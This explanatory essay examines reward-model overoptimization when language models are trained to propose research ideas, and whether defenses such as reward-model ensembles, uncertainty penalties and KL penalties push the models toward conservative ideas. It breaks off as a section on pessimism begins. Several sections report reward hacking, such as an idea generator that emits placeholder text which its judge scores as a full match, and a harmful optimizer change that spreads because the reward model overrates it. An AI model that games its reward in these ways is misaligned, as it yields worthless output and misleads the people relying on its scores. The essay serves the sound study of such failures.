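# Why defenses against reward overoptimization can entrench research conservatism

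## How AI systems are trained to propose research ideas, and how that training goes wrong

Several groups now train language models to propose research. Given a paper or an open question, such a model writes a title and abstract for a new study, or a short plan for an experiment. Few developers can afford to train it by carrying out every proposal and measuring the result. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, calculate that this would cost more than 16 million dollars even for proposals to improve a small language model, because the training needs 25,600 trials and each takes about 45 hours on a high-end chip. Developers therefore usually use a *reward model*, a second model that scores a proposal without anyone carrying it out, and adjust the first model until its proposals score well.

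A reward model learns from past examples, such as which papers the community cited, which answers experts preferred, and which experiments worked. If an AI system proposes a way of training neural networks that has almost nothing in common with those examples, the proposal might be the start of a new field or fluent nonsense. In either case, its score depends on whatever surface features it happens to share with familiar work. Further training will then produce more nonsense if the score is wrongly high, or steer the system away from a good idea if it is wrongly low. Most of the standard defenses against wrongly high scores lower the scores of unfamiliar outputs. The suspected side effect is *research conservatism*, a preference for directions close to existing work over unfamiliar ones of equal or greater expected value.

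### A judge and an idea generator

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pair of models that make a good running example. The reward model, Scientific Judge, takes the titles and abstracts of two papers and outputs A or B for the one it predicts will have more citations, with no third option for papers unlike anything in its training data.

To train the judge, Tong and colleagues started from 2.1 million preprints published through 2024. They matched papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count. That left 720,341 pairs. Physics supplied 83% of them, while biology, economics, finance, statistics and electrical engineering together supplied 2%. On 1,000 held-out pairs with wider citation gaps, training raised accuracy from 58.1% to 77.3%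 for the judge with 4 billion parameters and from 69.7% to 82.7% for the one with 30 billion. Each pair was shown in both orders and counted as correct only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score about 25%.

The *policy* is the model that the reward model helps to train. Here it is Scientific Thinker, which takes the title and abstract of a highly cited recent paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. The *reference model* is the model that training starts from, here an off-the-shelf Qwen3 model that already writes plausible follow-ups. *Reinforcement learning* trains the policy from this starting point in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the policy writes several ideas for the same paper, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the high-scoring ideas more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable.

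Since the judge only compares, Tong and colleagues score ideas by tournament. The policy writes $G = 8$ ideas for a seed paper, the judge compares each with every other (28 matches), and an idea's reward is the share of its matches that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j),$$

where $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if idea $o_i$ beats idea $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. An idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns about 0.71. The average reward in a group is always exactly one half, whether the eight ideas are excellent or worthless, so the reward contains no warning that all eight have moved into territory where the judge's comparisons mean little.

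A further term in the objective charges the policy for drifting from the reference model. The measure of drift is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

in units called nats. If the trained policy $\pi$ writes some proposal 20 times as often as the reference model did, that proposal contributes $\log 20$, about 3 nats, weighted by how often it now appears. Training subtracts this quantity times a coefficient, and the product is the *KL penalty*. Tong and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001 for the idea generator, against 0.03 when they trained the judge, so the leash is long.

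After training, the 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas beat those of its base model 81.5% of the time on 200 seed papers, as judged by a majority vote of three other language models. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The voting models also received the same prompt as the reward model, a question about citation counts, so an error they all shared would count as success. When Tong and colleagues trained the same generator against a judge with no citation training, it still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain over an even split therefore came from optimizing against an ordinary language model's opinion, and the citation data added about 8.5 points.

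*Best-of-N sampling* is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy generates N outputs, and the user keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A laboratory would be doing this if it sampled 100 follow-up ideas and pursued only the highest-scoring one. Selection also shifts the output distribution, by $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, or about 3.6 nats for $N = 100$.

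An output is *out of distribution* when it is so unlike the reward model's training data that its score is unreliable. For Scientific Judge, a field ecology abstract would be mildly out of distribution, and a proposal without precedent in any discipline would be extremely so. This is different from a large KL divergence, though people often conflate them. KL divergence compares the policy with the reference model and does not directly measure how far an output is from the reward model's training data. In many chat experiments the two roughly coincide, because the reward model was trained on the reference model's own outputs. Scientific Judge was trained on papers by human scientists, so a proposal can be typical of the Qwen3 model's outputs but unlike the judge's training data, or similar to that data but unusual for Qwen3.

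### Overoptimization

Training that optimizes hard enough against a reward model exploits the reward model's mistakes. A *reward hack* is an output that scores high because of such a mistake. *Overoptimization* means continuing to train past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the reward model's score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of overoptimization, made at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation.

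Measuring true quality is expensive because people have to judge every output, so the researchers replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies alone and tracked the gold score during optimization. In research, the gold model would correspond to a field's considered judgment decades later, and the proxy to a citation-based judge.

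The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for the distance from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score $R$, one for best-of-N sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d).$$

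Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at $e$ times that distance. Beyond the zero point, the optimized policy is worse than the one that training started from. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it held when they tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

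Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, expected true reward would keep rising with the proxy score. Selecting on the proxy would waste some effort on noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance, but quality would not fall. The observed decline therefore needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues expect that it comes mainly from out-of-distribution outputs. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They offer this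 as an interpretation and did not isolate it experimentally, but it is the reason for aiming defenses at unfamiliar outputs.

These results are no longer recent, and they came from a synthetic setup. The gold model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, so the experiments could not reveal errors it shared with the proxies. Gao and colleagues also cautioned against extrapolating because they thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically. Still, the general pattern has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

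Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. They conclude that $K$ should grow in step with $\log M$, since a larger $K$ risks overoptimization. When the amount of data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power. If anything like this holds for research ideas, which nobody has tested, collecting more citations will give an idea generator very little extra room to depart from its reference model.

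### The same failure on research proposals

There is now direct evidence from research too. Lin and colleagues trained a policy to propose changes to a language model's architecture, training objective or optimizer. Its reward model, another language model, predicted the gain from each change, with 100 records of real experiments in its prompt. To check these predictions, the team trained models with a sample of the proposed changes. When the records stayed fixed, the reward model ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time at first, but only 37% of the time by step 128 of training, which is worse than chance.

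For one optimizer change in one family of tasks, the reward model predicted gains between 0.7 and 1.25 on a normalized scale, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. Because training used only the prediction, the change rose from 30% of the proposals in that family to 79% by step 64. Overoptimization made the proposals more alike, which complicates the view that a policy explores freely unless defenses restrict it.

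Lin and colleagues' remedy is to periodically run the current policy's top-rated proposals and add the measured outcomes to the reward model's records. The share of the bad optimizer change then fell to 8%, and ranking accuracy stayed above 60%. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar benefit. Under simplifying assumptions, spreading the same distance $d$ over $k$ rounds with fresh labels adds $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the final gold score.

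When the ideas are free text, the reward hacks are cruder and sometimes stranger. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) rewarded an idea generator when a language-model judge found that its idea matched the abstract of an accepted conference paper. The generator drifted toward ideas that were too long or too vague, and it also produced placeholder text instead of an idea. The judge, which had the real abstract in its prompt, filled in the missing idea itself, compared it with the abstract and gave full marks. Reward hacking can also occur when training a judge. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that it occurred consistently in first attempts to train one by reinforcement learning alone.

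### Which defenses idea generators use

The standard defense beyond the KL penalty is an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that score the same output and whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used chat instructions to test the best-known versions, which either take the lowest score in the ensemble or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Scoring an output below its estimated value in this way is called *pessimism*.

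None of the idea generators described above penalizes ideas on which several judges disagree, and no published one appears to. Tong and colleagues use a single 4-billion-parameter judge and a weak KL penalty. Lin and colleagues cap extreme predictions and add a bonus for uncommon kinds of proposal, which, if anything, counteracts conservatism. Salimi and colleagues use a panel in which two analysts argue and an evaluator decides, but it returns a single yes-or-no verdict with no penalty for disagreement. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses no reward model. Its reward is the measured result of running each idea, with zero for ideas whose code fails. The average reward rose over training but the best reward did not, which is a drawback in research, where one excellent idea can matter more than many decent ones.

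The hacks already on record give developers good reason to add the standard defenses to idea generators, and the worry is about what happens when they do. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) describes one such defense in a neighboring field. A model designs workflows for generating images, and an ensemble of reward models, trained on different splits of the data, scores them. If the reward models disagree about a workflow by more than a set threshold, it earns zero reward, however high its average score. Under the same rule, a research proposal that produced this much disagreement would earn zero whether it was a breakthrough or nonsense.

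## How each defense lowers the score of an unfamiliar idea

Training compares ideas for the same paper, so subtracting one point from every idea's score would change nothing. A defense makes the policy more conservative when it lowers the scores of unfamiliar ideas more than those of familiar ones, and how much more depends on what the defense measures. Ensembles measure disagreement between reward models. Other methods, which need only one reward model, measure how far an output is from typical examples or check for very improbable words. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

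### Disagreement between reward models

Suppose a laboratory replaces its one judge with five, each of which gives every idea a numerical score. Coste and colleagues build such an ensemble by training the same model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. If the data contain many examples like a given idea, training brings all five models to roughly the same score. For an idea unlike anything in the data, training does little to remove the differences introduced by the seeds, so the five scores can end up far apart.

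Writing $R_i$ for the score from model $i$ and $k$ for the number of models, Coste and colleagues compare three ways of combining the scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

The plain mean of the five models' scores has no penalty, so if one model wildly overrates an idea, a fifth of its error remains in the average and training can exploit it. *Worst-case optimization* (WCO) uses the lowest score. It is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the idea, but a single low score determines the result, however high the other four are. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* (UWO) subtracts the variance of the scores from the mean, after multiplying the variance by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the developer chooses.

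Take three follow-ups to a paper on training neural networks. Idea A adjusts the learning-rate schedule of a known method. Idea B borrows a model of succession from ecology to explain the order in which a network acquires its abilities. C is a hack, a worthless abstract full of fashionable phrases that all five judges overrate because they learned from the same citations. The five scores are:

- A: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 (mean 1.0, variance 0.004)
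- B: 3.0, 2.5, 0.2, 2.0, 0.8 (mean 1.7, variance 1.096)
- C: 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 (mean 2.0, variance 0.004)

| Rule | A (familiar) | B (unfamiliar) | C (hack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| Mean − 2 × variance | 0.99 | −0.49 | 1.99 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.90 |

The hack wins under every rule. Its scores are as close together as A's, so a penalty on disagreement costs it almost nothing.

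B scores higher than A on the mean but lower on the minimum. The two ideas tie where $1.7 - 1.096\lambda = 1.0 - 0.004\lambda$, at a $\lambda$ of about 0.64. Coste and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.5 for best-of-N sampling and 0.1 for reinforcement learning, and B would score higher than A at either setting.

That comparison is only loose, because the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the gap between the means but quadruples the variances, which moves the tie to a $\lambda$ of about 0.32. Scientific Thinker's tournament rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 0.25. With an ensemble of judges and $\lambda = 0.5$, the most extreme disagreement would lower an idea's score by 0.125, less than the value of one of its seven matches. A developer who copies a coefficient from a chat experiment could impose a severe penalty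 on unfamiliar ideas or almost none.

The variance rule can also score an idea lower than any judge did. At $\lambda = 2$, B scores −0.49, although the harshest of the five judges gave it 0.2, and B falls below that 0.2 for every $\lambda$ above about 1.37. Because the rule squares deviations, it also penalizes a score above the mean as much as one equally far below it. Suppose four judges score an idea at 1.0 and the fifth scores it at 3.5. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 1.0, so it falls behind A once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.5, even though none of the five scored it below A's average. The minimum rule ranks this idea ahead of A, at 1.0 against 0.9.

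Taking the minimum lowers scores more as the ensemble grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. This difference barely affects familiar ideas, because their scores have a small standard deviation. For B, whose standard deviation is just above 1, going from five judges to ten would lower the score by roughly another 0.4 points.

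During training, these penalties also change which outputs the policy learns to produce. Coste and colleagues ran experiments with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. When they trained a policy on the plain mean, disagreement among the reward models rose about 2.5-fold. With a variance penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, it rose about 20%. The penalty kept the policy among outputs on which the models agreed, which include both good familiar ideas and shared mistakes like C.

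### One expression behind the ensemble rules

Coste and colleagues took their rules from other areas of machine learning and compared them by experiment. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from a single expression. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chat models.) The derivation starts from the usual objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, and replaces each idea's single score with a probability distribution $p(r)$ over its possible true rewards. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each of the five scores a probability of one fifth.

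Training still needs one number per idea. To get a cautious one, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a gloomier distribution $Q$ but pays $\beta$ for every nat of divergence between them:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\}.$$

The adversary's best choice is $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability toward low scores. Substituting it back gives

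$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

For B with $\beta = 0.25$, the adversary puts 92% of the probability on the score of 0.2 and most of the rest on the score of 0.8. The average is then 0.25, and the penalty for shifting probability adds back 0.33, so B's effective reward is 0.58. The familiar idea, A, wins at this setting with an effective reward of 0.99, which is barely below its mean because A has no very low score for the adversary to exploit.

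When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary cannot afford any change and the expression becomes the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free, all the probability moves to the lowest score, and the expression becomes the minimum. Between these limits it expands into a series,

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ a measure of lopsidedness (the third central moment). For a Gaussian distribution everything after the variance term vanishes, which leaves $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. This is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

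The variance rule can push B below its lowest score because it is a Gaussian approximation, and a Gaussian's tail extends down indefinitely, including to rewards far below any the ensemble produced. The full expression always lies between the lowest score and the mean. At $\beta = 0.25$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 2$, B gets 0.58 from the full expression and −0.49 from the approximation, so about half of B's markdown comes from the approximation. The idea with one enthusiastic judge has no score below 1.0, so under the full expression its effective reward is at least 1.0 for any $\beta$, and it always beats A.

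Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian formula as a default, since small ensembles give poor estimates of the later terms. Even for the variance, they put the typical relative error at about 71% with five models. They also divide the squared deviations by $k-1$, where Coste and colleagues divide by $k$. This raises B's variance from 1.096 to 1.37 and lowers the $\lambda$ at which B ties with A from 0.64 to 0.51. At $\lambda = 0.5$, B's lead over A shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02, so the choice of divisor can determine whether an unfamiliar idea like B survives.

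Setting $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ is also awkward if $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, because the formula then penalizes disagreement more when the KL penalty is weaker. A KL coefficient of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used with their ensembles, would imply $\lambda = 50$, or 500 times the value they used for reinforcement learning. B would then score about −53. Hahami and colleagues set the two coefficients equal for simplicity but say they need not be. They also suggest that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may compensate for variances that misstate the real uncertainty.

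The same framework can also reward uncertainty. Suppose the designer does not fear exploitation and averages over the possible rewards, in a Bayesian treatment where an idea's chance of being optimal grows as $e^{r/\beta}$. The effective reward is then $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ for a Gaussian. At $\beta = 1$, B would score 2.15 and overtake the hack, which stays at about 2.00. The uncertainty term can therefore have either sign, and choosing the minus sign reflects a judgment that errors in the reward model are a bigger danger than missed opportunities.

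### Distance from familiar examples

Running five reward models takes a lot of memory, and a single model can supply its own measure of unfamiliarity. Inside a typical reward model, a large network turns the text into a list of numbers, the *embedding* $e$, and a final layer multiplies these by learned weights $\phi$ to produce the score $\phi^\top e$. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that the embeddings generalize well because they come from training on vast amounts of text, while the final weights depend entirely on the preference data. Their uncertainty measure asks how much those data say about the weights that matter for a given output:

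$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \rho I + \sum_{j} e_j e_j^\top.$$

The sum runs over every output in the reward model's training data, $\rho$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the overall scale.

In a simplified case, every embedding has length 1 and points along one of a few perpendicular directions. If $n$ training examples point the same way as a new idea, then $U = b/\sqrt{n + \rho}$. With $\rho = 1$, an idea has an uncertainty of $0.01b$ if its direction has 9,999 examples and $b$ if its direction has none. Physics makes up 83% of Scientific Judge's training pairs, while five other fields share 2%. If physics had one direction and those five fields had another, their ideas would carry about 6.4 times the uncertainty of physics ideas. A physicist's routine follow-up would start with an advantage over an economist's, whatever the quality of either.

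Subtracting a multiple of $U$ from the score penalizes an output based only on where its embedding lies. The matrix $M$ includes outputs that lost their comparisons as well as those that won, so an idea resembling thousands of rejected papers counts as familiar. The theory behind $U$, which assumes an infinitely wide network, bounds the gap between the estimated and true reward in both directions. B's true value could therefore be as far above its score as below it, but a pessimistic rule uses only the lower bound. Unlike with an ensemble, agreement among judges doesn't protect an idea from the penalty. If C's fashionable phrases give it an embedding unlike those of real abstracts, it loses points here even though it lost none in the ensemble.

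Zhang and colleagues warn that heavy penalties of this kind can stop a policy from finding the right direction for improvement. The trouble with penalizing ideas one by one is that each idea meets its own worst case. The weights $\phi$ that make B look worst may differ from the weights that make another unfamiliar idea look worst, and both cannot be correct. Their method, AdvPO, looks for one set of weights, within the range that the data allow, that is worst for the policy's output as a whole relative to a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. From their solution, the charge on a single idea works out as

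$$b\,\frac{e^\top M^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}},$$

where $g$ is the difference between the average embedding of the policy's outputs and that of the reference responses. This charge can never exceed the $U$ of the idea itself. It reaches $U$ only if the idea is unfamiliar in the same direction as the policy's overall drift. A hundred proposals that were each strange in a different way would pay little, because their differences would largely cancel in $g$, while a single odd habit running through all of the policy's proposals would pay in full. That seems a sensible way to treat research ideas, although Zhang and colleagues designed it for chat and summaries.

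Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, detect unfamiliar outputs by training a second network to imitate part of the reward model. The target $T(x,y)$ is the reward model's internal state, at some chosen layer, when it reads prompt $x$ and response $y$. A smaller network $P$ learns to predict that state from typical responses. On similar responses its predictions are good, and on strange ones they tend to be bad. The method, which they call *caution*, subtracts the squared error from the reward:

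$$r_{\text{caution}} = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2.$$

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added the same prediction error to an agent's reward. This method, called curiosity, encourages the agent to explore situations that its predictor has not learned. Yu and colleagues use the same detector but subtract the error from a response's score. On school mathematics problems, this largely stopped best-of-N sampling from getting worse as N grew.

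How much an unfamiliar idea loses depends on design choices unrelated to the idea. If the predictor is too powerful, it reconstructs even strange inputs accurately and the penalty shrinks, so Yu and colleagues got better results from smaller predictors with larger errors. The choice of typical responses used to train the predictor matters more. They sampled theirs from the language model itself, as a convenient substitute for the reward model's training data. A laboratory that did this for research would penalize B for being unlike what its model usually writes, even if human ecologists and computer scientists had published many similar papers. Training the predictor on published abstracts would probably give a better measure of unfamiliarity.

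The weight on the penalty can be very high. Yu and colleagues put the reward and the prediction error on a common scale and varied the penalty's weight from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (prediction error alone). A weight of 0.8 gave the best accuracy. If the reward had the remaining 0.2, as the endpoints imply, one standard deviation of unfamiliarity cancelled four standard deviations of predicted quality. This may do very little harm in school mathematics, where each problem has a known answer that a typical response often reaches. But an idea generator with the same weighting would produce almost only typical ideas.

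The caution penalty can also lower a response's score because of its presentation. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty dropped it to 996th. They think it probably dropped because it lacked the required format for the final answer. The lower rank was correct for that response, but the same reason would apply equally to a good research idea in an unusual layout.

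### A floor under unsupported words

The methods above score a complete output. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, intervene at each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes in one step. They also train the reward model to predict the next token in its training data. Let $p_D(a \mid s)$ be the predicted probability of token $a$ after the text so far, $s$. A token is *supported* if this probability is above zero, or in practice above 1 in 10,000.

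Reinforcement learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each token, meaning the total reward to expect after writing it. Dai and colleagues change the update for that value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right] & \text{if } a \text{ is supported,} \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text with the new token added, $a'$ is the token after that, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The first line is the ordinary update. The second assigns the lowest possible value (−15 in their experiments), no matter how highly the reward model would score the finished text.

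Under B, the score depends most on the word that joins the two fields. A model of machine-learning abstracts might give the ordinary word "ecological" less than 1 chance in 10,000 after "we describe the training of neural networks as an". If so, the value drops to the floor at that word, and training makes the word less likely. Earlier words also lose value if the policy sometimes continues from them to the unsupported one. An abstract that reaches the same comparison through steps that are each plausible after the last may lose no value. Because B tests each step separately, it can miss a very original combination of ordinary steps, and it can penalize a routine idea for one odd term.

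Dai and colleagues give evidence that reward scores are less reliable for responses with unsupported tokens. In three repeated runs, their reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when they included unsupported tokens. They also prove that once the policy stops using unsupported tokens, every supported token has the same value as in ordinary training. Ensembles and KL penalties lack this property because they also lower the scores of familiar outputs, at least a little. But the floor applies to every unsupported token, however high its score. Under a variance penalty, a large enough mean could still make up for B's deduction. Dai and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response at all. A research question unlike any in the reward data could be such a prompt.

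### The KL penalty

The KL penalty charges $\beta$ points for each nat of divergence. Suppose the reference model proposes some idea with probability $q$, counting every way of wording it. A policy that moves all its probability onto that idea, and otherwise words it as the reference model would, has a KL divergence of

$$\log \frac{q}{q \cdot q} = \log \frac{1}{q}.$$

If the reference model would propose an idea once in a million attempts, the idea's negative log-probability under that model is 13.8 nats. The penalty then lowers its score by 2.8 points at $\beta = 0.2$ and by 0.14 points at $\beta = 0.01$. For a one-in-a-hundred idea, the negative log-probability is 4.6 nats, and the penalties at the same two values of $\beta$ are 0.92 and 0.05 points.

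In practice the policy spreads its probability over many ideas. The best possible policy under the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

so each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Let the reference model propose A once in a hundred attempts and B once in a million, and use their mean scores of 1.0 and 1.7. At $\beta = 0.2$, B's lead of 0.7 points multiplies its odds against A by $e^{3.5}$, about 33. It started out 10,000 times less probable, so A remains about 300 times as probable as B. At $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is $e^{70}$, and B wins overwhelmingly. To draw level with A, B needs a lead of about 1.84 points under the stronger penalty and 0.09 under the weaker one.

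The strong penalty can also hold back C, which every ensemble rule let through. It restrains a hack like C only to the extent that the reference model rarely produces it. If C is a one-in-a-million output, its lead of 1.0 over A raises its odds relative to A by a factor of 148, and A is still about 67 times as probable. But if the reference model writes fashionable nonsense as often as it writes A, C ends up 148 times as probable as A.

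These two coefficients come from Coste and colleagues, who needed 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization with a single reward model but only 0.01 with a pessimistic ensemble. In the example, a one-in-a-million idea with B's scores would lose 2.8 points under the KL penalty alone at $\beta = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a variance penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, it would lose 0.14 for its rarity and 0.11 for the disagreement, about 0.25 in total. Adding a defense can thus reduce the total penalty on unfamiliar ideas, if it lets the developer relax a blunter one. The example's scores are invented, so we don't know how large this effect would be in a real idea generator.

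The KL penalty is blunt partly because it applies to text, and an idea is only one aspect of a text. If every text expresses exactly one idea, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{text}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{ideas}) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{idea}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{wording} \mid \text{idea})\right].$$

The wording term can easily be the larger one. Suppose an abstract has 200 tokens and the reference model's uncertainty about how to phrase a given idea averages half a nat per token. Settling on one typical wording for the idea then adds about 100 nats to the policy's divergence from the reference model, seven times as much as choosing a one-in-a-million idea adds. A policy can therefore use much of its allowed divergence on adopting a house style, which leaves less for unusual content.

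Dai and colleagues instead criticize the KL penalty for ignoring where the reward model is reliable. The penalty would lower a research generator's score for moving toward published topics that the reference model rarely mentions, even if the reward model had been trained on thousands of examples of them.

At the coefficient of 0.001 that Tong and colleagues use, the penalty has little effect. An idea with a probability of one in a million is penalized by 0.014, about a tenth of what the generator gains by winning one more match.

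## The view that the trade-off is built in and worsens with each round of training

In 2025 the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes made the case for a built-in trade-off in a parenthetical remark, while discussing how reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's errors on unfamiliar inputs. He wrote that a penalty on out-of-distribution outputs might limit the damage but would also stop the AI from coming up with novel ideas and unconventional solutions.

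Byrnes didn't elaborate, but there is a simple argument for the remark. An out-of-distribution penalty depends only on how different a proposal is from the training data, and a breakthrough can be as different as nonsense. If the reward model could distinguish good unfamiliar proposals from bad ones, its scores for them would already be reliable, and the developer wouldn't need the penalty.

### One signal with two signs

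The methods lend this view some support. Curiosity and the caution penalty of Yu and colleagues use the same prediction error with opposite signs. Curiosity adds the error because an agent that visits an unfamiliar situation learns what happens there. The caution penalty subtracts it because the method chooses among finished responses and can't reliably estimate the quality of unfamiliar ones. On this view, a more accurate detector would not make an idea generator more open, because it would penalize new ideas more precisely.

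Yu and colleagues also found that typicality can be a better guide than the reward model when the reward model is weak. They had trained their predictor on school mathematics, and they tested their method on BigBench-Hard, a very different set of difficult reasoning tasks. Picking the response with the highest reward out of 512 gave an accuracy of 1.7%. Picking by typicality alone gave 22.1%, and combining the two gave 11.0%. A developer who applied this lesson to research would choose the most ordinary of 512 proposals, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that proposal to be good, because the test tasks have correct answers that a typical response sometimes contains.

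*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports what may be the same drawback during training. The policy summarized Reddit posts, and an ensemble of five reward models scored the summaries. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of the five scores eliminated overoptimization and raised quality as measured by a separate gold model. However, the ensemble's own score ended up lower than without the penalty. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty may limit exploration of unfamiliar outputs, "whether these outputs are high-quality or low-quality".

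They did not test this explanation. We would also expect a lower ensemble score if the penalty had removed only reward hacks, since hacks inflate that score. Because the summaries improved overall, any good outputs the penalty excluded must have mattered less than the bad ones it excluded. Zhai and colleagues do list over-conservatism as a limitation, particularly toward good outputs close to the training distribution.

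### What pessimism guarantees

The theory of pessimism comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from a fixed set of past trials and cannot run new ones. An idea generator trained against a frozen reward model is in much the same position. The theorems provide strong guarantees, but these depend on what the data contain.

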